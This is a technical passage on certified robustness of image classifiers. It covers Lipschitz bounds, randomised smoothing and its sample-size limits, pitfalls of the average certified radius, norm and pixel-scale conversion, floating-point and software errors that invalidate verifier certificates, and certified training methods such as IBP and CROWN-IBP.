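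$$L_{y,i} = \|w_y - w_i\|_2 \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \|W_k\|, \qquad r(x) = \min_{i \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_i(x)}{L_{y,i}}.$$

$\|W_k\|$ is the operator norm of layer $k$, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. $w_y$ and $w_i$ are the last layer's weights for classes $y$ and $i$. ReLUs add no factor because they never increase the distance between two vectors.

This method can greatly underestimate the robust radius. Consider a two-neuron network with lead $0.09 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.9) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1.0)$, where $s = x_1 + x_2$. All four first-layer weights are 1, so that layer's operator norm is 2. The last layer's weights differ by (1, −1), which has length $\sqrt{2}$. The bound is therefore $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$, and the lead of 0.19 at the original input gives a radius of 0.067. But the lead is at least 0.09 for every input, so the true robust radius is infinite.

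Part of the loss comes from multiplying the layers' worst cases. The first layer stretches most when both neurons move together, but the last layer responds most when they move in opposite directions. The lead can change at a rate of at most $\sqrt{2}$, and using that rate would double the radius to 0.134. The rest of the loss comes from assuming that the lead keeps falling at its steepest rate until it reaches zero.

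Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the same losses for a convolutional network trained without special regularisation. The layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the steepest slope near each image instead would have increased the radius by only another factor of 1.13, and the smallest adversarial perturbation their attack found was still 1.82 times that radius. The three factors multiply to about 80. Li and colleagues also describe Lipschitz bounds as loose for typical networks, though they can be tight for networks trained to keep them small.

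The advantage is speed, because an evaluator calculates the bounds once per network and each image then needs only one ordinary pass and a few divisions. The certificates are sound only if $L$ is an upper bound, since too small a value would make every radius too large.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing turns any network, called the base network, into a smoothed classifier and certifies that classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the image. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base network would return most often over all such noisy copies.

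Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius that researchers now generally use. Suppose that the base network returns class A for a share $p$ of the noisy copies. Shifting the image by $\delta$ shifts all the copies with it. In the worst case compatible with $p$, a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ separates class A from the rest, and the share falls to

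$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Class A keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which means that the answer cannot change within

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius from these class probabilities alone, because beyond $R$ some base network with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

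Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the base network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a fresh set of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on $p$. With a failure probability α of 0.001, the usual choice, this bound exceeds the true $p$ in at most 0.1% of runs.
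4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and put the bound into the radius formula in place of $p$. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the candidate receives 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower confidence bound is about 0.989, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.57. If the candidate is the correct class, the image counts towards certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.57. A wrong candidate or an abstention counts as a failure at every radius.

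The noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to an MNIST image has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.25 × 28 = 7. An ordinary network may fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues train the base network on noisy images. The method makes no assumptions about the network's architecture, which allowed them to certify a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They describe smoothing as the only certified defence shown at the time to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

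The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network, so the guarantee holds in use only if every prediction is also made by a vote. Prediction needs fewer samples than certification, but the classifier abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force frequent abstentions by making the vote nearly even with a change slightly smaller than $R$.

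Li and colleagues call certificates of this kind probabilistic, unlike the deterministic ones from interval bounds or branch and bound. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates on 10,000 images is at most 10, or 0.1 percentage points. Certified accuracy could therefore slightly exceed true robust accuracy, which cannot happen with a sound deterministic verifier. Rerunning with a different seed also changes the vote counts slightly, so an image whose radius is close to the reported one can gain or lose its certificate.

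Some evaluations use a second formula,

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up. The simpler formula assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival, so it never gives a larger radius. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, the two-class formula can certify an image even when the top class has less than half the votes. If $p_A$ is 0.45 and $p_B$ is 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the simpler formula gives none. In practice, the evaluator has to use a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$.

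### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote can't prove that $p$ is 1, because the base network might give another answer on a rare noisy copy that the sample missed. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower confidence bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, since a network with that value of $p$ would produce a unanimous vote with probability exactly α. The largest radius that the procedure can return is therefore

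$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With α = 0.001, this gives:

| Samples per image | Lower confidence bound on p | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Above 1,000 samples, each tenfold increase adds less to the radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but the formula gives about 218,000.

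This limit explains why curves for smoothed classifiers fall gradually and then drop straight to zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the training method CAT-RS has a certified accuracy of 48.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and 0% at 1.00. The limit at that noise level is 0.95, so even a perfectly robust classifier would score 0% at 1.00.

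A rerun with fewer samples can look like a failed reproduction for the same reason. At σ = 0.5, the CAT-RS network has a certified accuracy of 27.1% at radius 1.50. Someone who used only 1,000 samples per image on the same weights could not certify any radius above 1.23, so they would report 0% at radius 1.50.

The number of samples matters less for images whose radius is well below the limit. If 99% of the noisy copies agree, 1,000 samples give a radius of about 1.98σ and 100,000 give 2.29σ, while unlimited sampling would give 2.33σ. In *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a reproduction of a related method, the average certified radius barely rose beyond 10,000 samples. The failure probability α has a smaller effect. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the limit at 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very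 sensitive to α.

### What the average certified radius hides

Zhai and colleagues adopted the average certified radius because certified accuracy curves often cross. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, their network had a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.25 and 43% at radius 0.75. A competing network, which Salman, Yang and colleagues trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier for *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, had 67% and 47%. Neither network is better at every radius, but Zhai and colleagues' network has the higher average certified radius, at 0.556 compared with 0.538.

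Sun and colleagues object that the average radius depends too heavily on easy images. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is fairly flat near $p = 0.5$ and very steep near $p = 1$. At σ = 1 with 100,000 samples, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image adds the same amount to the average, although only the second change corrects a wrong answer.

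Their simplest example compares two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. The first ignores the image and always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the dataset. The second gets 90% of the noisy copies right for every image. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, their average certified radii are:

| Samples per image | Always the same answer | 90% right on every image |
| --- | --- | --- |
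| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples grows. Beyond 200 samples, the classifier that ignores the image stays ahead, because its unanimous votes let the radius keep growing on half of the images. At 100,000 samples its average radius is about 1.91, while the other classifier's radii level off below 1.28. At a fixed radius of 1.0, however, the classifier that ignores the image would have only half of the images certified, and the other almost all of them.

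The same thing happens to some extent with real networks. Sun and colleagues deliberately designed a training method that favours easy images. It discards hard images partway through training, shows easy ones more often, and searches for noise that makes the network fail on them. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5:

| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
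| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method that favours easy images has the highest average certified radius, and it certifies 23.0% of images at radius 1.75, compared with 4.8% for training with Gaussian noise alone. At radius 0, however, it classifies 9.4 percentage points fewer images correctly. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii, but they object that a single average hides the accuracy lost on hard images. In a survey of 13 papers from major conferences, they found seven that claimed the best results based on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

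They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, using the best σ for each radius. If the number of samples varies between evaluations, they suggest publishing the distribution of $p$ across the test images, estimated from a large sample. If one classifier has more images than another above every value of $p$ from 0.5 to 1, it is better for any number of samples.

Choosing the best σ for each radius is reasonable for comparing training methods, but the resulting curve doesn't describe any single network. Cohen and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3.0, with σ = 1.00. The σ = 0.25 classifier can't certify anything at radius 3.0. Salman and colleagues plot "upper envelopes", which take the best result at each radius from a large grid of networks. Someone who certifies one of these networks should expect its curve to fall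 below the envelope at some radii.

### Converting norms and pixel scales

Smoothing and the Lipschitz formulas above both give ℓ2 radii, while most of the MNIST results for interval bounds and mixed-integer programming use ℓ∞. The numbers aren't interchangeable. Changing all 784 pixels by $r/28$ each produces an ℓ2 change of length $r$, because the square root of 784 is 28. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of $r$ therefore guarantees only

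$$\epsilon_\infty = \frac{r}{\sqrt{784}} = \frac{r}{28}.$$

Tobler and colleagues evaluate MNIST networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. A certificate at this radius guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.056, which is less than the usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 even though 1.58 is the larger number. An ℓ∞ certificate at 0.3 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.3. Neither certificate implies the other, so comparing their certified accuracies doesn't show which network is more robust.

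To guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST through this conversion, a smoothed classifier would need an ℓ2 radius of 8.4. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius it can certify is 3.81σ, so σ would have to be at least 2.2. Noise with that standard deviation would leave hardly any digit recognisable, since 2.2 is more than twice the full range from black to white.

The conversion is more useful at small radii. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 2/255 × √3072 = 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that ℓ2 radius, compared with 50.0% for an earlier IBP network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Their result holds with high probability, while the IBP result is deterministic.

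The pixel scale can cause an even less visible error. Many programs standardise MNIST images before passing them to the network, by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.3081. Subtraction doesn't affect the size of a change, but division makes every change 3.25 times as large. If a program applies ε = 0.1 after this step, the change on the original scale from 0 to 1 is only

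$$0.1 \times 0.3081 = 0.031.$$

To test a radius of ε = 0.1 on the original pixels, the program must use 0.1 / 0.3081 = 0.325 on the standardised scale. If it uses 0.1 instead, its proofs are valid only for a radius of 0.031 on the original pixels, and the certified and adversarial accuracies reported for ε = 0.1 are too high. A later evaluator who applies ε = 0.1 to the original pixels will get lower figures from the same weights. Clean accuracy does not reveal the mistake because it involves no radius.

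The same correction applies to the other methods. A smoothing radius is measured on the scale where the program adds the noise. A Lipschitz bound that leaves out the standardisation step gives a radius on the standardised scale, which must be multiplied by 0.3081. For colour images, programs often divide each colour channel by a different standard deviation, so a single ε on the standardised scale allows changes of different sizes in red, green and blue.

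### What a reported radius must state

Another evaluator needs the following information to repeat or compare a result:

- The norm, and for a converted result also the norm and radius of the original proof.
- The pixel scale, including whether the radius applies before or after standardisation.
- The radius used in training and the radius used in testing. These can differ, and someone who retrains with the testing radius by mistake will get a different network. For smoothing, the same applies to σ.
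- The test images. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, where each image accounts for 0.2 percentage points and the sampling error is larger.
- The failure probability, or a statement that the certificate is deterministic. A smoothing result also needs the number of samples and the radius formula.

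## When rounding and software errors invalidate a certificate

A deterministic certificate has no failure probability in theory, but rounding and software bugs can invalidate it. The proofs behind interval bounds, branch and bound, and Lipschitz certificates assume exact real arithmetic. Verifiers and networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Rounding can push the verifier's lower bound above the true margin, or make the network in use compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof. A bug in the verifier can cause much larger errors than rounding.

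### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. The correct class's score is 8.46 + 1.57 − 10.0, which is exactly 0.03, and the only other class scores 0.01, so the correct class's exact lead is 0.02.

If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 10.03 to 10.0, and subtracting 10.0 leaves 0. The computed lead is then −0.01, and the answer is wrong. If it starts with 8.46 − 10.0 instead, using the same weights and image, it gets −1.54, and adding 1.57 gives 0.03. No step needs rounding, so the lead is 0.02 and the answer is right.

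Real formats keep about 7 significant digits in single precision (32 bits) and about 16 in double precision (64 bits), but they still round off digits beyond that limit. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, where evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ from left to right gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

A weighted sum in a network can have hundreds of terms, which graphics processors add in parallel groups. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding error, can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. This rarely changes the answer on an ordinary image, because the highest class score usually exceeds the next highest by far more than the rounding error. But a certificate only requires this lead to stay positive, so it may be almost zero somewhere within the radius,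 and rounding could change the answer there.

### Radii slightly too large

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for adversarial examples just inside radii that programs had certified. They started with linear classifiers, where a simple formula gives the exact robust radius, so no adversarial examples should exist inside it. For 45 classifiers that each separate two MNIST digits, they found such examples for up to 23.24% of the test images.

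Most of these violations depended on how Jin and colleagues measured the change to the image. Computing its ℓ2 length also involves rounding, which can make the result too small. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the length instead, the highest rate fell to 0.16%, and 34 of the 45 classifiers had no violations.

In one experiment on neural networks, researchers first found an adversarial example for each image, then ran a verifier to check whether it would certify a radius large enough to include that example. A sound verifier should never certify such a radius.

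| Verifier | Network | Radii tested | Wrongly certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed-integer | 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer | 100 hidden neurons, no negative hidden weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |
| β-CROWN | 1 hidden neuron, no negative hidden weights | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |

Jin and colleagues chose a different radius for each image, always one that ended at a known adversarial example, so these percentages don't mean that 15.8% of the certificates in a published MNIST result are false. At a fixed radius such as 0.1, rounding matters only for an image whose nearest adversarial example lies almost exactly 0.1 away. Jin and colleagues also measured all of these changes with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which had inflated the rates for linear classifiers.

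Rounding can have very little effect on certified accuracy. Suppose certified accuracy falls by one percentage point when the radius grows by 0.01, and rounding overstates every radius by 0.00001. Then about 0.001% of the images would have a false certificate, or about 0.1 images in a test set of 10,000.

### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the three-digit example, adding from left to right then puts the first sum between 10.0 and 10.1, and the lead between −0.01 and 0.09. The lead's lower limit is negative, so the verifier does not issue a certificate. When Jin and colleagues applied this method to randomly generated linear classifiers, the success rate of their searches fell to 0%, from about 50% under the looser measurement of length.

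Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is simpler but doesn't give a guarantee, because the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier for which even a margin of 0.1 was too small. The largest errors they report, around 1,000, come from inputs in the billions, far outside the range of pixel values.

Outward rounding also has to cover every step of the calculation, including any general-purpose solver that the verifier calls. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on an older test network that other researchers had designed to trigger numerical errors in verifiers. Three of the verifiers, all of which use an optimisation solver, gave wrong results.

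### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Even a verifier that rounds outwards at every step can certify an image that the deployed network gets wrong. If the verifier in the three-digit example subtracts first, no rounding occurs and it finds a lead of exactly 0.02. This lead is correct for the real-number network, so the verifier certifies the image. But a deployed network that adds from left to right computes −0.01 and returns the wrong class.

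Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs that the deployed network computes. They prove that the first property doesn't imply the second. To show how large the difference can be, they built MNIST networks to behave differently in different computing environments. One network scored 98.11% in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run on the same graphics processor with the same library each time, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

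Szász and colleagues then ran the eight verifiers, among them Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them. All eight passed on one of the four constructed networks, four failed on a second, and all eight failed on the other two. One of the two networks on which every verifier failed had behaved normally in all eight environments tested. The verifiers' failures on that network therefore concern an order of addition that could occur but that Szász and colleagues never observed.

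This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks. The problem matters most to someone who downloads weights from an untrusted source, because a certificate for the real-number network doesn't rule out behaviour that someone has hidden in the arithmetic.

A verifier can give a guarantee about the deployed network if the environment always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Such a certificate covers only that environment, so a new processor, library or batch size can require a new proof. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover all possible orders. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, and they prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest, whether by value or by absolute value, doesn't always find it. They don't offer a practically sound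 verifier, but they mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error can be bounded, as a possible alternative.

### Bugs in verifiers

A bug can invalidate far more certificates than rounding. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson wrote a certifier for networks with small Lipschitz bounds, but a bug made it underestimate these bounds for some networks. Tobler and colleagues altered an MNIST network to trigger the bug, and the certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

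Such errors are hard to find when nobody knows the right answer. If one verifier certifies an image and no attack succeeds, the proof may be correct or the attacks may be too weak. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides test problems with known answers. It has 26 small networks with 206 planted adversarial examples that strong attacks fail to find, so a verifier that certifies any of these cases has made an error.

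Two leading verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each certified ten of them in one setting. All ten involved average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of values with their means. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to a software package that assumed neighbouring patches never overlap. Because both verifiers relied on this package, their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. The developers have since fixed the bug.

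A third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, certified 29 of the 206. The errors occurred on networks with activation functions other than ReLU or with a transformer architecture, and their cause is unknown. No verifier wrongly certified any of the 137 cases that used only ReLUs and ordinary convolutional or fully connected layers, the kind of network used for most MNIST results. This is encouraging, but the verifiers had only 100 seconds per case and often returned no answer.

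Organisers of the field's annual competition have since adopted these tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every problem has a counterexample, so any "robust" verdict probably indicates a bug. The following year's results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. These are the four highest-ranked tools in the main track:

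| Tool | Problems solved | Marked incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| αβ-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |

The last column counts false "robust" verdicts and cases where a tool reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. It misses false proofs that no other tool refuted. αβ-CROWN's one error and eight of NeuralSAT's 94 came from the SoundnessBench problems. NeuralSAT's other 86 came from a benchmark of text classifiers.

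The tools gave fewer incorrect answers on image classifiers. One benchmark had 60 problems from six networks with certified training, and the problems were chosen to include many that are hard to verify. Only Agate, an unfinished tool, gave incorrect answers there, on three problems. No tool gave an incorrect answer on two other image benchmarks, which had 200 problems each. These networks are the closest in the competition to those in published certified-training results. However, most of the problems have no independently known answer.

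### A certifier with a proof of its own code

After finding the bugs, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that can prove code meets its specification. Their specification allows the program to certify an output only if every input within the ℓ2 radius gives the same class. The proof covers the code itself, so it rules out the programming and rounding errors that affected the earlier certifier.

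The program certifies images with a separate Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes, using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. When it has to approximate, it always overestimates the bound, because a bound that is too small could produce a false certificate. The earlier program used a method that approaches the true value from below to estimate how far each layer can stretch a vector. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with one that approaches from above. To save time, their program shortens intermediate results to 16 decimal places, but it calculates a limit on the resulting error and adds it to the bound.

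They tested the certifier on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of clothing. The figures in brackets are the differences, in percentage points, from the unverified program's results on the same network.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Answer proved stable | Stable and correct | Time to compute bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% (−0.02) | 95.40% (−0.01) | 17 minutes |
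| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% (−0.05) | 79.54% (−0.03) | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% (−0.30) | 35.95% (−0.22) | 19 hours |

The 83.65% for Fashion MNIST includes misclassified images whose wrong answer is provably stable. Counting only correctly classified images gives a certified accuracy of 79.54%. The two programs' results differ by 0.05 points, or five test images. These five certificates weren't necessarily false, since the programs calculate their bounds differently. But the close agreement suggests that the bugs had little effect on networks that nobody had altered to trigger them.

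The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants usually added to each weighted sum). Its proof assumes a few standard mathematical theorems, and users have to trust Dafny. The specification describes the network in real-number arithmetic, so the problem that Szász and colleagues identified remains, and Tobler and colleagues name it as a key subject for future work.

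Another approach is to have the verifier output a proof for each image, which a separate program can check. A bug in the verifier then can't cause a false certificate to be accepted, as long as the checker is correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing versions of this approach work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require such proofs from every competitor.

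### Checking certified accuracy against adversarial accuracy

Readers can detect some errors without examining code. For the same weights, images and radius, certified accuracy can't exceed adversarial accuracy. If a paper reports a certified accuracy of 93.80% and a new attack lowers adversarial accuracy to 93.50%, at least one figure is wrong. The verifier may be unsound, the attack may have exceeded the radius, or the two programs may have used different pixel scales. Randomised smoothing is a partial exception because its failure probability allows a few false certificates.

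Checking that certified accuracy does not exceed adversarial accuracy would have exposed the bug behind the 98.42% result, because adversarial accuracy was no more than about 13%. But this check can miss smaller errors. For Mao and colleagues' MNIST network, 9,380 images have a certificate, 9,430 survive attack, and the attack succeeds on 424. Even if all 424 of those images were among the 9,380 with certificates, the network would pass the check, because 9,380 is less than 9,430. Comparing the two lists image by image is a much stronger test, because no image should be both certified and successfully attacked.

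If an image is on both lists, the next step is to confirm the counterexample, because rounding can affect both the measured size of the change and the network's output. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted range, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to meet its limits exactly and ran every network with one fixed software version. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it kept its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise a tool that had certified the same problem. They acknowledge that some borderline cases could still give different results on another system.

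A valid counterexample refutes one image's certificate and lowers certified accuracy only from 93.80% to 93.79%, but the error behind it may also affect the other 9,379 certificates. If the correct class's score is only 0.0000001 below another class's at the counterexample, rounding is a plausible cause, and the certificates most in doubt are those whose lower bounds were also very close to zero. If the gap is 0.5, rounding is very unlikely to be the cause in an ordinary network, and the verifier probably has a bug. The evaluator should then check every image again with a verifier that doesn't share its code.

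## How networks are trained to be certifiable, and what it costs in clean accuracy

Certified accuracy depends on the weights as much as on the verifier. Verifiers usually can't prove that ordinarily trained networks are robust at the radii researchers care about, even when attacks on them fail. Certified training makes networks easier to prove robust, usually by minimising a bound on the worst-case loss. It also lowers accuracy on unmodified images, by about one percentage point on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and by more than 35 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

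### Why resisting attacks isn't enough

A network trained only on unmodified images can still classify most images correctly under attack at a small radius. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained such a network on MNIST, with a clean error of 0.65%. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps and ten random starts, the error rose to 27.72%, so the network got about 72% of the images right. But they couldn't verify the network beyond trivial bounds within their time limits. At ε = 0.2, the error under attack reached 99.57%, which left almost nothing to verify.

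Adversarial training, which uses images altered by PGD, makes a network much more resistant to attack but doesn't make it easy to verify. For example, Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network has 93.83% adversarial accuracy but about 0% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. The certified figure is based on only ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Even if the verifier could certify 26% of the test set, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about one time in 20. The result therefore rules out a certified accuracy near 90%, but is consistent with either 0% or 10%.

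Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points the attack visits, but a verifier has to bound the network's output over the whole allowed region, and adversarial training doesn't penalise weights that make those bounds loose. Suppose two neurons always take the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer multiplies one by 100 and the other by −100. Their contributions cancel on every input, so an attack can't exploit them, but interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent and allow their sum to be anything from −100 to 100.

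A complete verifier can recover the lost precision, but it usually takes longer when more ReLUs are unstable. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable ReLUs by sampling inputs within the radius. The share was lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training, and lower still with certified training. At ε = 0.1, their IBP network had about a third as many unstable ReLUs as a network trained with EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training.

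Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier determined whether a small PGD-trained network was robust at ε = 0.1 for all but 3% of the test images. But adversarially trained networks become nearly impossible to certify when the network or the radius is larger.

### Training against interval bounds

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If $d_i$ is the correct class's lead over rival $i$, the loss on one image is

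$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-d_i}\Bigr),$$

which shrinks as the leads grow. IBP training replaces each lead with its interval lower bound. No perturbation within the radius can push a lead below that bound, so the resulting loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. An attack gives a loss that is never larger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

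The two-neuron network with lead $0.09 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.9) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1.0)$ shows how training on this loss changes a network. Its two inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6, and $s$ is their sum. The true minimum lead is 0.09, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.65, while the interval bound is −0.11, which gives an IBP loss of 0.75. If the second neuron had weight $-w$ instead of −1, the interval bound would be $0.09 - 0.2w$, so training can lower the loss by reducing $w$. At $w = 0.4$ the bound is 0.01, and intervals can now certify the input.

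The smaller weight applies to every other image. If the second neuron had helped to tell sevens from ones, the network would now be worse at that. Certified training lowers clean accuracy because this happens across thousands of neurons.

Gowal and colleagues tightened the loss by bounding the correct class's lead over each rival directly, instead of bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. Suppose a neuron ranges from 0 to 1 and has the same weight in the scores of the correct class and a rival. Bounding the scores separately allows the neuron to change the lead by up to that weight in either direction. Subtracting the weights first gives zero, so the neuron has no effect on the lead.

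IBP training also needs little computation. In Gowal and colleagues' tests on a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and an earlier certified method based on linear relaxation took two minutes.

### Raising the radius gradually

IBP training often fails if it starts at the full radius. The initial weights are random, so the intervals widen from layer to layer and the loss is very large. Switching neurons off is an easy way to reduce the loss, and a network whose output doesn't depend on its input has perfectly tight bounds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on the interval loss alone frequently diverges.

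Gowal and colleagues therefore mix it with the ordinary loss on unmodified images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly raises ε to its target and lowers κ. Gowal and colleagues found that a final κ of 1/2 worked well on all their datasets. Kaulen and colleagues describe the original method as lowering κ to 0, so the phrase "standard IBP schedule" alone doesn't specify the final κ, which is an important setting.

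A network can be trained at a larger radius than the one it is tested at. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on MNIST at ε = 0.2, and it had a clean error of 1.06% and a verified error of 2.23% at ε = 0.1.

Later researchers made the method more stable. Mao and colleagues use starting weights that keep the intervals from growing with depth, a penalty that controls how many neurons are on or off early in training, and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over a group of images. They apply these changes to every certified method they test, so "IBP" in their results refers to a considerably better version than the one from 2018.

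### Tighter bounds and CROWN-IBP

Early training methods based on linear relaxation did worse than IBP at large radii, even though their bounds are tighter. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with one of these methods while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 passes through the data. The weights in the second layer didn't grow during training, and from about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink while the verified error climbed. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the method restricts the weights too much. Tighter relaxations may also make the loss discontinuous and therefore harder to minimise, an explanation that Melis and colleagues cite.

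Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN-IBP, trains networks against the mixed interval and linear bound of the same name. This gives a tighter loss early in training, when interval bounds are loosest. Another weight, β, can then shift training from the linear bound to the interval bound as ε grows. The original version takes longer when there are more classes. A later version avoids this by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding the correct class's lead over each other class.

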